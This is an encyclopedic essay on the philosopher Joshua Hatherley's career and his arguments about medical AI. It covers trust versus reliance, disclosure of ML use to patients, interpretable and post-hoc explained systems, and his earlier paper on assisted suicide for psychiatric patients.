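# Joshua Hatherley: career and work in the philosophy of medical AI

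## Education, academic posts and present role

Joshua Hatherley is a philosopher and bioethicist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine. He earned his doctorate at Monash University in Melbourne, spent his first postdoctoral years at Aarhus University in Denmark, and then moved to the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (CPAI) at the University of Copenhagen. Most of his papers concern how using software in diagnosis and treatment affects the relationship between doctors and patients, and how much doctors need to understand about that software. He has also written about generative AI and, at the start of his career, assisted suicide.

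### Medical machine learning and the black box

The software is mostly machine learning (ML). Developers build an ML system by collecting examples and letting a training procedure find the rule, whereas a programmer writes out the rules of a conventional program. To build a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, developers gather thousands of photographs of the back of the eye, each with a specialist's verdict attached. At first the system's outputs are little better than guesses. The training procedure repeatedly compares them with the specialists' verdicts and adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce the error. Eventually the system can grade photographs from patients who were not in the collection. Other medical ML systems estimate which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, or help chemists search for new drugs.

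Many of the most accurate systems are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of numbers, often millions of them, with each layer feeding into the next. Anyone with access can print out the numbers, but a doctor who read them would not find a line for "leaking blood vessel" or learn why the system reached its verdict on her patient. Such systems are called black boxes because users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the steps between. This matters in medicine because a doctor who doubts a colleague's reading of a scan can ask what the colleague saw, but cannot get a comparable answer from a black box. Some ML systems are simple enough for people to read directly, and Hatherley has written at length about whether hospitals should prefer them even if they are somewhat less accurate.

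### Studies at Monash

After an honours BA, Hatherley took a Master of Bioethics at Monash University, where he began a PhD in 2019. *Josh Hatherley*, a student profile the university published that year, traces his interest in medical ethics to earlier work in the medical sector. His worries at the time were fairly general: bias in the data and in the people who interpret the results, and the theft of electronic health records. Without more research, he said, "we're sleepwalking into the technological future". *Joshua Hatherley*, a Monash Lens author page from his time as a PhD candidate, describes the project more narrowly, as a study of the ethical trade-offs in designing and using new health technologies.

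Hatherley's main supervisor was Robert Sparrow, a Monash philosopher who writes on the ethics of new technologies. Justin Oakley, also at Monash, co-supervised. Hatherley held an Australian Government Research Training Program scholarship for the degree.

### The paper on assisted suicide

Hatherley's first paper was about physician-assisted suicide rather than AI. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* received the manuscript in April 2019 and published it online that August. In physician-assisted suicide, a doctor supplies a lethal substance at the patient's request and the patient takes it. Many people who support the practice for patients with terminal bodily illness oppose it for patients whose illness is psychiatric. In *Is the exclusion of psychiatric patients from access to physician-assisted suicide discriminatory?*, Hatherley (2019) examined three arguments for this distinction. He assumed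 that assisted suicide is permissible for bodily illness and did not defend the practice itself.

Some argue that doctors should refuse psychiatric patients' requests for assisted suicide because such a request must be autonomous and well considered, and mental illness often impairs the capacity to make one. Hatherley accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, since mental illness does not always impair that capacity. He relies on the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, in which researchers tested how well patients with depression, schizophrenia or a physical illness, along with healthy controls, understood and reasoned about treatment. The psychiatric patients as a group showed deficits more often, but the researchers concluded that even a diagnosis of schizophrenia does not rule out competence. Hatherley argues that doctors owe each patient an individual assessment,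 and that refusing all psychiatric patients because of a group average is discrimination.

Hatherley considers two objections. Critics had pointed out that Dutch doctors who assessed such requests made only global judgments of capacity, which were not detailed enough for so grave a decision. Hatherley agrees, but answers that this is a reason to raise the standard of assessment. The second objection is that a wish to die may itself be a symptom of the illness, even in a patient who reasons well. Hatherley thinks this combination so unlikely that it "verges on clinical irrelevance", a strong claim for which he relies on a single chapter by the psychiatrist Joris Vandenberghe. He also takes a safeguard from Vandenberghe, an assessment lasting at least a year, with at least ten sessions, while the doctors keep looking for alternatives to death.

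The argument from prognosis is harder to answer. The ethicists Blikshavn, Husum and Magelssen argued that psychiatric diagnoses describe symptoms, not causes, so one label covers patients with very different conditions, and nobody can be confident that a given patient will not recover. They cited documented remissions after as long as 29 years of depression. Hatherley replies that the same ignorance of causes also makes the next treatment less likely to work. Dutch figures for 2011 to 2014 show that at least 68 per cent of the psychiatric patients who received assistance in dying had been ill for more than 11 years. Hatherley considers a patient who has suffered for, say, 15 years, has tried a wide range of treatments, passes a careful test of capacity and knows that recovery remains possible. He holds that this patient may reasonably prefer certain relief to a small chance of getting better,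 and that refusing assistance overrides their self-determination without serving their interests. This seems to me the centre of the paper, and it depends heavily on his answer about capacity, because the choice is the patient's only if the patient is competent to make it.

Opponents' last argument was that if the practice became institutionalised, psychiatrists would expect less of treatment and research, and patients would lose the hope on which recovery partly depends. Hatherley replies that research showed no sign of decline in Belgium and the Netherlands, which had allowed assisted suicide for psychiatric suffering for 17 years, and that the Netherlands had the world's highest psychiatric research output adjusted for GDP. The Dutch figure gives only limited support, since it compares the Netherlands with other countries and not with itself before the change. He argues more convincingly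 that hopelessness also makes physical illness harder to bear, so a cancer patient may ask to die because doctors have called the case futile. Anyone who accepts that risk for cancer patients, or trusts safeguards to contain it, needs a further reason to reject the same risk for psychiatric patients.

Hatherley concludes that where the law already allows assisted suicide for bodily illness, excluding psychiatric patients on any of these three grounds is unjustifiable discrimination. In a later staff profile, Aarhus University's *Joshua James Hatherley*, he says more bluntly that the exclusion itself is a form of discrimination. The paper does not fully establish this broader claim. A patient with terminal cancer is close to death anyway, while a patient with depression may have decades to live, and this difference is not among the three grounds he discusses.

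Zeljka Buturovic, of the Institute for Social Sciences in Belgrade, responded in the same journal with *Embracing slippery slope on physician-assisted suicide and euthanasia*. She objected that Hatherley's reasoning removes the distinction between psychiatric and bodily illness only by also removing the one between patients and healthy adults. Her example is a healthy woman who has lost her child. The loss is irreversible, the woman believes that her suffering will never end, and nobody can guarantee that she is wrong. Buturovic argued that if this woman qualifies for assisted death, so in the end does someone whose love is unrequited or whose favourite restaurant has closed. She also warned that psychiatric patients are more likely than the physically ill to have organs fit for transplant, and that a visible link between assisted death and organ donation could damage public trust in both.

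In *Medical assistance in dying for the psychiatrically ill*, Hatherley (2021) answers that he never proposed capacity and resistance to treatment as sufficient conditions for assistance in dying. They may be necessary, but psychiatric patients are eligible because they are ill. He says Buturovic's example uses "irreversible" in two senses, since the fact that the child's death cannot be undone does not mean that the mother has a psychiatric illness that resists treatment. He calls the feared effects on trust and organ donation largely speculative, and recommends monitoring for them and reconsidering the practice if they appear.

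This answers the restaurant case, but the case of the bereaved mother is more difficult. If her grief lasted 15 years and no treatment relieved it, Hatherley would have to count it as an illness or explain why equal and equally lasting suffering should matter less without a diagnosis. He does neither in his two-part reply of a few pages. The wider dispute has continued without him. *Assisted suicide and the discrimination argument* (2024), published in *Bioethics*, discusses whether people with mental illness can meet eligibility criteria based on autonomy and benefit to the patient.

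### Work with Robert Sparrow

By the time the first paper appeared, Hatherley had turned to medical AI, and he wrote much of his student work on it with his supervisor. Their first joint paper, *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019), surveyed the field, covering the hopes for the technology and a long list of worries, including surveillance, the loss of skills among health workers and a shift of power inside hospitals. They singled out two questions for philosophers: what care looks like when clinicians deal with data as much as with people, and how much weight a machine's advice should have in a medical decision. Hatherley's thesis is largely an answer to the question about care.

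In 2020 the two published a reply to *Deep Medicine*, a book in which the cardiologist Eric Topol predicted that AI would give doctors more time for their patients. A paper on adaptive ML systems, which keep learning after a hospital starts using them, followed in 2023. Two more papers came out in 2024: a defence of interpretable medical AI, written with Mark Howard of Monash, and a paper with Oakley and Chris Bain on whether using adaptive systems counts as medical research.

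Sparrow, Hatherley's supervisor, is listed first on the two earliest papers, while Hatherley is listed first on the 2023 paper on adaptive systems. In a declaration in his thesis, Hatherley put his share of the interpretability paper at 60 per cent, Sparrow's at 30 and Howard's at 10. He put the split for the 2023 paper at 60 to 40 between himself and Sparrow. He had already published "Limits of trust in medical AI", one of his best-known papers, as sole author in 2020.

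Sparrow, Hatherley and Howard also shared a grant from Facebook for the project "The uses and abuses of black box AI in emergency medicine". Sparrow was principal investigator and Hatherley was associate investigator. Meta Research's *Facebook announces award recipients of the Ethics in AI Research Initiative* (2020) lists the project among eight winners from the Asia-Pacific region. Facebook ran the scheme with a research centre at the University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, and said its purpose was to support independent research.

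He completed the doctorate in September 2023. The thesis, *Data over dialogue*, argues that medical ML is more likely to harm relationships between clinicians and patients than to improve them. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, gives the date as 2024. *Dr Joshua Hatherley*, a page from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, gives September 2023 but has a plainer title about the ethical challenges of using ML in health care, which may have been a working title.

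### Aarhus and Copenhagen

Hatherley started as a postdoc in Aarhus University's Department of Philosophy and History of Ideas on 1 January 2024. The notice of his appointment, *Joshua Hatherley*, describes a project on how new technologies affect human relationships and decision-making. The project is broader than medicine, but health care remained at the centre of his work. On his staff profile he listed the opacity of AI systems, their effect on relationships between clinicians and patients, and the problem of monitoring and regulating them once they are in use. He also mentioned an interest in how people talk about AI, such as "trusting" a system or having it as a "colleague". This continues a claim from his doctoral years that medical AI is not the kind of thing a person can properly trust.

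From Aarhus he moved to CPAI in Copenhagen. CPAI's *About the center* describes a research collective of philosophers and computer scientists that also includes linguists, physicists, neuroscientists and artists. Philosophers can help AI researchers say what fairness is or what counts as an explanation, and AI systems give philosophers new cases for old questions, such as how a physical system comes to represent anything. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the university, leads the centre, with Sille Obelitz Søe as co-lead.

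The funding comes from the Carlsberg Foundation, which awarded Søgaard DKK 15,022,229 (about two million euros) in 2022 to set up work on fairness, transparency and privacy in AI, according to Carlsbergfondet's *CPAI*. This work fits Hatherley's earlier research on explanation and transparency.

In August 2026 CPAI listed Hatherley as one of eight postdocs. The post has brought him co-authors from outside bioethics. The programme of PhAI (2025), a conference on the philosophy of AI, lists a paper he wrote with Iwan Williams, Ninell Oldenburg and other members of the centre on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside neural networks. He has also continued his medical work. A defence of after-the-fact explanations for black box systems appeared in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026, and the *American Journal of Bioethics* has accepted a paper on federated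 learning, which lets hospitals train a shared model without handing over their patients' records.

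## Trust, care and disclosure between doctors and patients

Hatherley's work on care and trust is largely a reply to Eric Topol. In *Deep Medicine* (2019), Topol wrote that AI's greatest benefit to medicine would be restoring trust and "the human touch" between patients and doctors, rather than reducing errors or curing cancer. He expected software to take over the record-keeping and much of the diagnostic work, and doctors to spend the time they saved with their patients. *AI and Medicine* (2020) summarises this hope as "deep empathy", which would result from removing whatever comes between caregivers and patients. Topol also expected that once machines had levelled out medical knowledge, the medical profession would look for doctors with emotional intelligence instead of brilliance.

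### Who gets the time that AI saves

Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?*, doubt that patients would get the saved time. Suppose a clinic books twelve patients for 15 minutes each, and software removes five minutes of typing from every appointment. The clinic can give each patient five more minutes of conversation, or it can book six more patients. They expect a for-profit clinic to book the six. They expect much the same of public hospitals, which face rising costs and also have reasons of fairness to treat more people. Managers concentrate on what they can measure, and care is harder to measure than the number of patients seen. Sparrow and Hatherley had also argued, in a 2019 survey of the field, that demand for health care has almost no limit once medicine includes preventing illness, so clinics will always have more patients to book.

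Sparrow and Hatherley based this forecast on incentives and had no data on what hospitals did with time that AI saved. A health system that paid doctors for longer appointments might get a different result. If the six extra patients would otherwise have gone without a doctor, shorter appointments could also mean more care overall, even if each patient got less. Still, the argument succeeds against Topol, who has shown only that longer appointments would be possible and needs a reason to expect them.

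Topol warned that hospitals might use the new efficiency to put more pressure on doctors, and he called on doctors to organise against this. Sparrow and Hatherley think it naive to expect them to succeed. Doctors who have lost skills they spent years learning, who fear for their jobs and whose employers use AI to monitor them are badly placed to win a political fight. American doctors failed to stop managed care in the 1990s, when insurers cut costs by restricting which treatments they would pay for, and later failed to keep badly designed electronic records out of their clinics.

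AI may not save doctors much time. Electronic records made data easier to enter, so hospitals demanded more of it. AI systems also need data, and somebody has to check their output. As Sparrow and Hatherley pointed out in the survey, a manufacturer worried about lawsuits will program its system to flag anything that might be relevant, and the doctor will have to read it all. They also doubted that software could follow a real consultation, with its accents, slang and body language. That doubt is less convincing now that language models can turn conversations into usable notes, but a careful doctor still reads the notes before relying on them.

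Automatic data-gathering could displace useful conversations between doctors and patients. A doctor who asks how a patient is sleeping may end up hearing about his divorce, and patients often learn from such conversations that the doctor is concerned about them. Sparrow and Hatherley also connect care with trust. If a patient comes to see the doctor as "the handmaiden to an AI" that really chooses the treatment, it becomes hard to say that she is caring *for* him, even if she cares *about* him.

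Hatherley (2023), in his doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue*, extends this into a general argument that medical ML will damage trust, care, empathy, understanding and communication. As a warning, he begins with William Schwartz's 1970 prediction that computers would soon help doctors with diagnosis and free them for bedside skills and the emotional side of illness. Topol's prediction is nearly the same, and the computers of Schwartz's day did not fulfil it. Hatherley argues that empathy will suffer because more administrative work will burn doctors out and the technology will distance them physically and psychologically from their patients. He also argues that understanding and communication suffer when doctors cannot follow a system's reasoning and so cannot explain their own advice.

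### Reliance and trust

The thesis takes its main argument about trust from a short earlier paper. The reasoning of Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI systems outperform doctors at central tasks such as diagnosis, doctors ought to defer to them.
2. When doctors defer, patients come to depend on the system where they used to depend on the doctor's judgment.
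3. Trusting someone requires more than relying on them. The one trusted must have the right motives, or be able to bear obligations.
4. AI systems have no motives and cannot bear obligations.
5. So patients who have to rely on AI for medical decisions lose some of the trust that makes their relationship with a doctor valuable.

In 2020 the claim about performance was mostly a prediction. Hatherley cited a 2019 review which found that deep learning systems matched health professionals on certain diagnostic tasks, but he noted that the literature was weak. Only 14 of the 31,587 articles returned by the reviewers' search compared the two on the same test data. The evidence is now much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* that month. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians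 worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

Hatherley takes the duty to defer from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdicts with it. This is hard to resist given the Microsoft figures. If a physician with the average score faced 100 of the very hard cases, she could be right where the system was wrong in at most 17, because it fails in only 17. The system would be right where she was wrong in at least 47. The result does not justify blind deference, because a doctor in a clinic has also examined the patient,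 which nobody can do in a simulation. But Hatherley's condition is no longer a distant prospect, at least for diagnosis.

Hatherley compares two people to show that trust is more than reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched a homeowner named Jane leave at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month. He relies on her to do the same next Monday, when he plans to rob the house. Brendan has a chronic illness that his doctor, Dr Smith, has helped him manage for 15 years. When his pain becomes much worse, he books an appointment, confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

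Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways. Russell Hardin held that I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. He added that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Annette Baier held that trust is reliance on a person's goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. Karen Jones added that trusting someone involves expecting them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Others say that I rely on you when I predict that you will do something and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it.

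Hatherley argues that AI does not qualify for trust on any of these accounts. A diagnostic system has no goodwill towards Brendan. If it misses a tumour and Brendan dies, it makes no sense to blame the system, and people will hold its designers, the doctor or the hospital responsible. Saying that we trust such a system is like saying that we trust the sun to rise. Hatherley therefore thinks the European Union's expert group on AI should have aimed for "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

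In the critique *Medical AI*, Mainz, a philosopher at Aarhus, discusses Hatherley's further claim that trusting someone places obligations on them. The claim is doubtful as it stands. Dr Smith owes Brendan competent treatment whether or not he trusts her, and she would owe the same to a patient who distrusted her and came only because no other surgery was open. Hatherley's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since it requires only that doctors can have obligations and machines cannot.

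It is harder to show that patients lose something because of the machines' limits. Hatherley grants that if AI were just another tool like a stethoscope, patients would go on trusting the doctor who used it, but he thinks this changes when the doctor defers to it. Yet Dr Smith may defer to a system because she wants Brendan to get the right diagnosis, and she remains answerable for that choice, so Brendan still has a doctor with the concern and responsibility that the machine lacks.

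The limited evidence suggests that patients see it this way. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025), an interview study, found that patients' trust in the tools came from good experiences with health professionals and depended on those professionals being accountable. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023) reports an experiment by Juravle and colleagues with hypothetical diagnoses. Participants trusted human doctors more than AI, and hearing that the AI had outperformed the doctor barely changed this. Trust in an AI's diagnosis rose when a human confirmed it, but an AI's confirmation added little to trust in a human's diagnosis. Apparently, a machine can be given authority over a diagnosis without gaining patients' trust. The loss Hatherley describes is clearest where no doctor has real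 control over the decision, or where the doctor approves whatever the system recommends.

### The dispute over trusting machines

Most of his critics dispute the claim that AI cannot be trusted. In *Trust does not need to be human*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) object that Hatherley begs the question by starting from trust between people, since a machine is bound to fail a test designed for humans. They propose "simple trust", in which a physician trusts a medical AI when she is willing to rely on it without gathering further information about whether it can do the job.

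In the thesis, Hatherley answers that people understand many concepts by comparison with central examples. When the linguists Coleman and Kay asked people which of several statements were lies, the answers depended on how closely each statement resembled a typical lie. Trust between friends or partners is the typical case of trust, so it is the right place to begin. As for simple trust, suppose that Stan has seen enough and stops watching Jane's house. On the new definition he now trusts her, which Hatherley thinks is plainly false. The example shows that "simple trust" is a kind of confident reliance, which is useful to describe but is not what Brendan has.

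Starke and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional machines*, defend trust in medical AI differently. They divide trust into reliability, competence and intentions, and argue that AI systems carry the intentions of the people who make them. Their example is the Berlin key, an old type of house key that tenants could not remove after coming in until they had locked the door behind them. The key enforces somebody's intention. Hatherley replies that the intention still belongs to that person. A carpenter may build a table to impress his family, but the table has no intention of impressing anyone. He gives a similar answer to Philip Nickel, who holds that clinicians trust an AI when they give it discretion over a task and expect that it both will and should perform well. Hatherley replies that we also expect this of an automatic pencil sharpener, and that whatever trust remains is trust in the developers.

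Starke and colleagues also point out that people ordinarily speak of trusting bridges, cars and institutions. Hatherley's answer is weaker here. He says that people often use "jealous" to mean "envious" without making the words synonymous. But words acquire new senses through widespread use, and "trust" may have a broad sense as well as a narrow one. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025), a paper on diabetes apps, takes this approach and distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Starke, Ferrario and 16 other experts began looking for common ground at a workshop in Lausanne in September 2022. Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, found no agreed definition across disciplines and treated trust as varying with its setting.

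None of this removes the loss that Hatherley describes. Even if everyone called Brendan's attitude to a diagnostic system "trust", the system would still have no concern for him and nobody could hold it to account. Following Mark Ryan, Hatherley also argues that calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it credits AI with a responsibility it cannot have, and so helps doctors, hospitals and companies avoid their own.

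### Whether doctors must tell patients

In the thesis, Hatherley imagines a patient who has been ill for over a year and has tried several treatments without success. A respected specialist recommends a long and painful treatment, and the patient agrees. Shortly before it begins, he learns that the specialist chose it on the advice of an ML system. Hatherley asks whether the specialist wronged the patient by not telling him.

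In 2023 Hatherley held that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use medical machine learning systems. He rejects this claim, which he calls the disclosure thesis, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). He does not discuss his earlier position there, although he had accepted several of the arguments he attacks. The article covers only systems that advise clinicians, not those that help deliver treatment, and only systems that stop learning before hospitals use them. In an interview for AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI—Should They Tell You?*, he agreed that there are many reasons why telling patients would be good, but his question is whether a doctor who doesn't tell them does something wrong.

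Some writers argue that ML systems are dangerous enough for patients to deserve a warning. Attackers can alter an image imperceptibly so that a system misreads it, systems often perform worse in a new hospital, and many are less accurate for some ethnic groups. Hatherley thinks the danger from attackers is exaggerated, because their most likely aim is insurance fraud and simple detectors catch the altered images very reliably. The other two dangers are real, but he argues that a hospital should deal with them before it uses a system, for example by testing it on local patients without using the results in their care, and by auditing it for bias. If the system is still unsafe, he argues, doctors should not use it at all. He adds that doctors are not required to disclose their own biases.

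But many risks are more than negligible and still acceptable. Surgeons take such risks every day, and they tell patients about them. On the podcast, Hatherley conceded that the available techniques reduce errors without eliminating them, and that he had seen no study directly comparing the biases of algorithms and clinicians. In his thesis, he had argued that using a system on patients from groups that were scarce in its training data resembles prescribing a drug for people on whom nobody tested it. He thought that if doctors should tell patients when a drug is untested on people like them, they should also tell them when a system's training data included few such people. The article does not answer this argument.

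Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients may refuse any involvement of AI in their diagnosis because they have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that AI will take control of key institutions. Patients can only exercise this right to refuse if they know AI is being used. Hatherley replies that the right would be far too broad, since patients also have rational concerns about managed care but have no right to opt out of it on those grounds. He adds that once manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray machines, hospitals would have to run a second set of equipment for patients who refuse.

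This seems right about fears for society at large, but patients also have concerns that affect them more directly. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) agrees that autonomy gives patients no unlimited say over a clinician's "cognitive aids", but still supports disclosure. It gives more weight to objections such as those about a hospital sending health records to an outside company. Hatherley had counted privacy as a reason to disclose in 2023, but it is not among the four arguments he considers in the article.

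Informed consent requires doctors to disclose "material" information, roughly what a reasonable patient would find significant for the decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that the use of AI is material because many patients would change their minds if they knew about it. They rely on studies of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm does better. Hatherley answers that those studies tested reactions to algorithms, not to doctors who consult them. Juravle's experiment gives this objection some support, because a human's confirmation raised trust in an AI's diagnosis. Hatherley also argues that patients' preferences alone cannot determine what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would still have no obligation to tell them about their sexuality.

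He borrows another reply from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, that doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing these for the patient, so there is no reason to single out an ML system. This is hard to reconcile with "Limits of trust", where he argues that doctors will have a duty to defer to AI once it outperforms them. They have no such duty to defer to a half-remembered lecture. Hatherley can say that the article concerns today's assistive systems and the earlier paper concerned future ones. But then his case against disclosure weakens as the systems improve, and the Microsoft results suggest that they have already improved a great deal at diagnosis.

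One argument for disclosure is that ML systems can have built-in values that threaten patients' autonomy. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to extend life, though some patients care more about its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses intended to keep blood sugar tightly controlled, at some risk of letting it fall dangerously low. In the thesis, Hatherley used both systems to argue that doctors must disclose their use of such systems. In the article, he replies that textbooks contain values too, and that the threat is negligible if the doctor understands the system's built-in values and discusses the options with the patient. A doctor who meets this demanding condition will have told the patient most of what matters, even without mentioning the software. Others worry that a doctor who relies on an opaque system cannot explain why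 she reached a diagnosis. Hatherley answers that disclosure would not help, because she would still be unable to explain it.

Hatherley also argues that compulsory disclosure could hurt patients. A hospital that used a poorly tested system could defend itself by saying that the patient knew and agreed. On the podcast he compared this to the terms and conditions that people accept without reading, and warned that patients would be overwhelmed with information. He offers no evidence that hospitals would use disclosure this way, and the worry applies to every kind of informed consent. A law could require disclosure and also state that disclosure does not excuse negligence.

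Another argument for disclosure, from honesty, is not among his four. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* (2024) points out that a patient who strongly objects to AI may never think to ask about it, and suggests that a truthful doctor should perhaps always mention it as a precaution. Some fertility clinics, for example, already use ML to help choose embryos, and *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* notes that it is unclear how many tell their patients. Hatherley could reply that these patients have already agreed to let the clinic choose. But if a patient would care, and the doctor has good reason to think so, staying silent is hard to defend even if the software is excellent.

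Legislators have begun to decide when patients must be told about AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires it whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, including the background advice that Hatherley thinks doctors need not disclose. The Italian rule should give researchers a chance to find out whether hospitals use disclosure to escape blame.

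## Explanation and opacity in medical AI

Doctors have long used treatments they did not understand. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like this to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds more cancers than a system whose reasoning doctors can follow, a hospital that insists on following the reasoning will miss cancers.

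Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024. They defend interpretable models, such as a decision tree with six questions or a score that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for smoking.

### Accuracy and what doctors do with it

The authors argue that a system can't help patients if nobody uses it. If clinicians prefer systems they can follow, developers have a reason to build them, even if they are somewhat less accurate. London could still reply that hospitals should train doctors out of this preference. So the authors also argue that the preference may be justified, because patients benefit from an accurate output only if the doctor interprets it well. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow 2022) describes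 two ways to interpret outputs badly. Some doctors see so many alerts that they start ignoring them, including the important ones, while others accept whatever the machine recommends and stop looking for themselves.

Some invented figures show how a more accurate system can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose an opaque system diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly and an interpretable one 86. A doctor using the opaque system has little basis for judging its diagnosis when she doubts it. She wrongly overrules it 10 times and catches 2 of its 10 errors, so 82 patients get the right diagnosis. With the interpretable system, she can see what led to each diagnosis. She wrongly overrules it 3 times and catches 7 of its 14 errors, so 90 patients get the right diagnosis. In such a case, a hospital harms its patients by buying the more accurate system. The authors therefore reverse London's charge, arguing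 that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

A well-known case supports them. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one readable model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The correlation existed because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who trusted the rule might have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers' neural networks were more accurate, but nobody could check them for similar rules.

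With other figures, the black box would come out ahead. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, accepts that whether interpretable systems produce better results is an empirical question. He cites an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that after-the-fact explanations make users overconfident, but the experiment tested interpretable models. Laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula, and those who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Doctors reading a familiar risk score may do better, but the result is awkward for Hatherley because it counts against the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its errors.

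The size of the accuracy gap also matters. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that interpretable models often perform as well as black boxes. Her claim is most plausible for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. It is much less plausible for systems like Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which work through a case by asking questions, because no interpretable model does this.

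### Explanations after the fact

Hospitals that use black-box systems can still try to explain them with post-hoc methods, which use a finished system's inputs and outputs to produce an account of its behaviour. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, such as age and blood pressure.

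Critics object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the system's reasoning. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", because they reassure doctors without giving them real understanding. In one experiment, some methods produced plausible saliency maps even for networks that had learned nothing.

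*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2025; published in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Its best evidence is a study of radiologists who used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Saliency maps made them 4.7 percentage points more accurate and helped them follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which the hypothetical doctor above could not do. Hatherley and his co-authors acknowledge that results vary and that people in another study did worse with explanations than without them.

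They also argue that explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a system, meaning that doctors can predict how its output would change if the input changed. An explanation can do this without being literally true. The philosopher Andrés Páez points out that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false in detail.

Finally, explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. The authors note that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. A manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his job may cite a lack of budget, which may still be a good reason. But they acknowledge that finding the money would not change his mind. The same problem could arise in a clinic. If a map highlights a shadow on the lung while the system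 is really responding to a mark left by one hospital's scanner, the doctor has a good reason to accept this verdict but can't rely on the map to predict how the system will judge the next scan.

Hatherley and colleagues suspect critics of a double standard, since human experts also give biased explanations that don't match how they reached their judgments, and doctors rely on them anyway. But in *A moving target*, Hatherley rejects a similar comparison between people and machines, pointing out that a human expert can answer questions and that one ML system may affect millions of decisions. Those differences matter here too, since a doctor can, for instance, press a radiologist for a better explanation.

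Hatherley's papers on interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are consistent because they make different comparisons. In 2022, he and his co-authors compared interpretable models with black boxes. In the later paper, he and his co-authors compared black boxes with and without explanations. An interpretable model can be the best option even if an explained black box is better than an unexplained one. This seems to be Hatherley's view, since he still says in *A moving target* that interpretable systems may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings.

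The papers are in some tension, though, because the more post-hoc explanations help, the weaker the case for giving up accuracy for interpretability. If the hypothetical doctor, with the help of saliency maps, catches 6 of the opaque system's 10 errors and wrongly overrules it only 4 times, 92 patients get the right diagnosis, two more than with the interpretable system.

The later paper also argues against the "silver bullet" thesis, which holds that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. It distinguishes several problems. A doctor may be unable to justify accepting an output, to detect bias in it, or to settle a disagreement with it, and a remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For instance, information about a system's reliability can help to justify relying on it without explaining how it works.

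### Systems that keep learning

Most approved medical ML systems are locked, meaning that they don't keep learning in use as adaptive systems do. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers could get adaptive systems approved by setting out in advance how the systems would change and how the company would control the risks. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, a 2026 paper, finds that regulators in the United States, the European Union and Korea have since taken different approaches.

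Hatherley and Sparrow argue that this debate overlooked the distinction between diachronic and synchronic variation. Diachronic variation, which they call "diachronic evolution", is change in one system over time. Synchronic variation is the difference that develops between copies of a system at different sites or in different patients. Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for predicting readmissions, one in a retirement town and the other near a university. If each copy learns from local patients, the same record may eventually score 30 per cent at one hospital and 18 per cent at the other.

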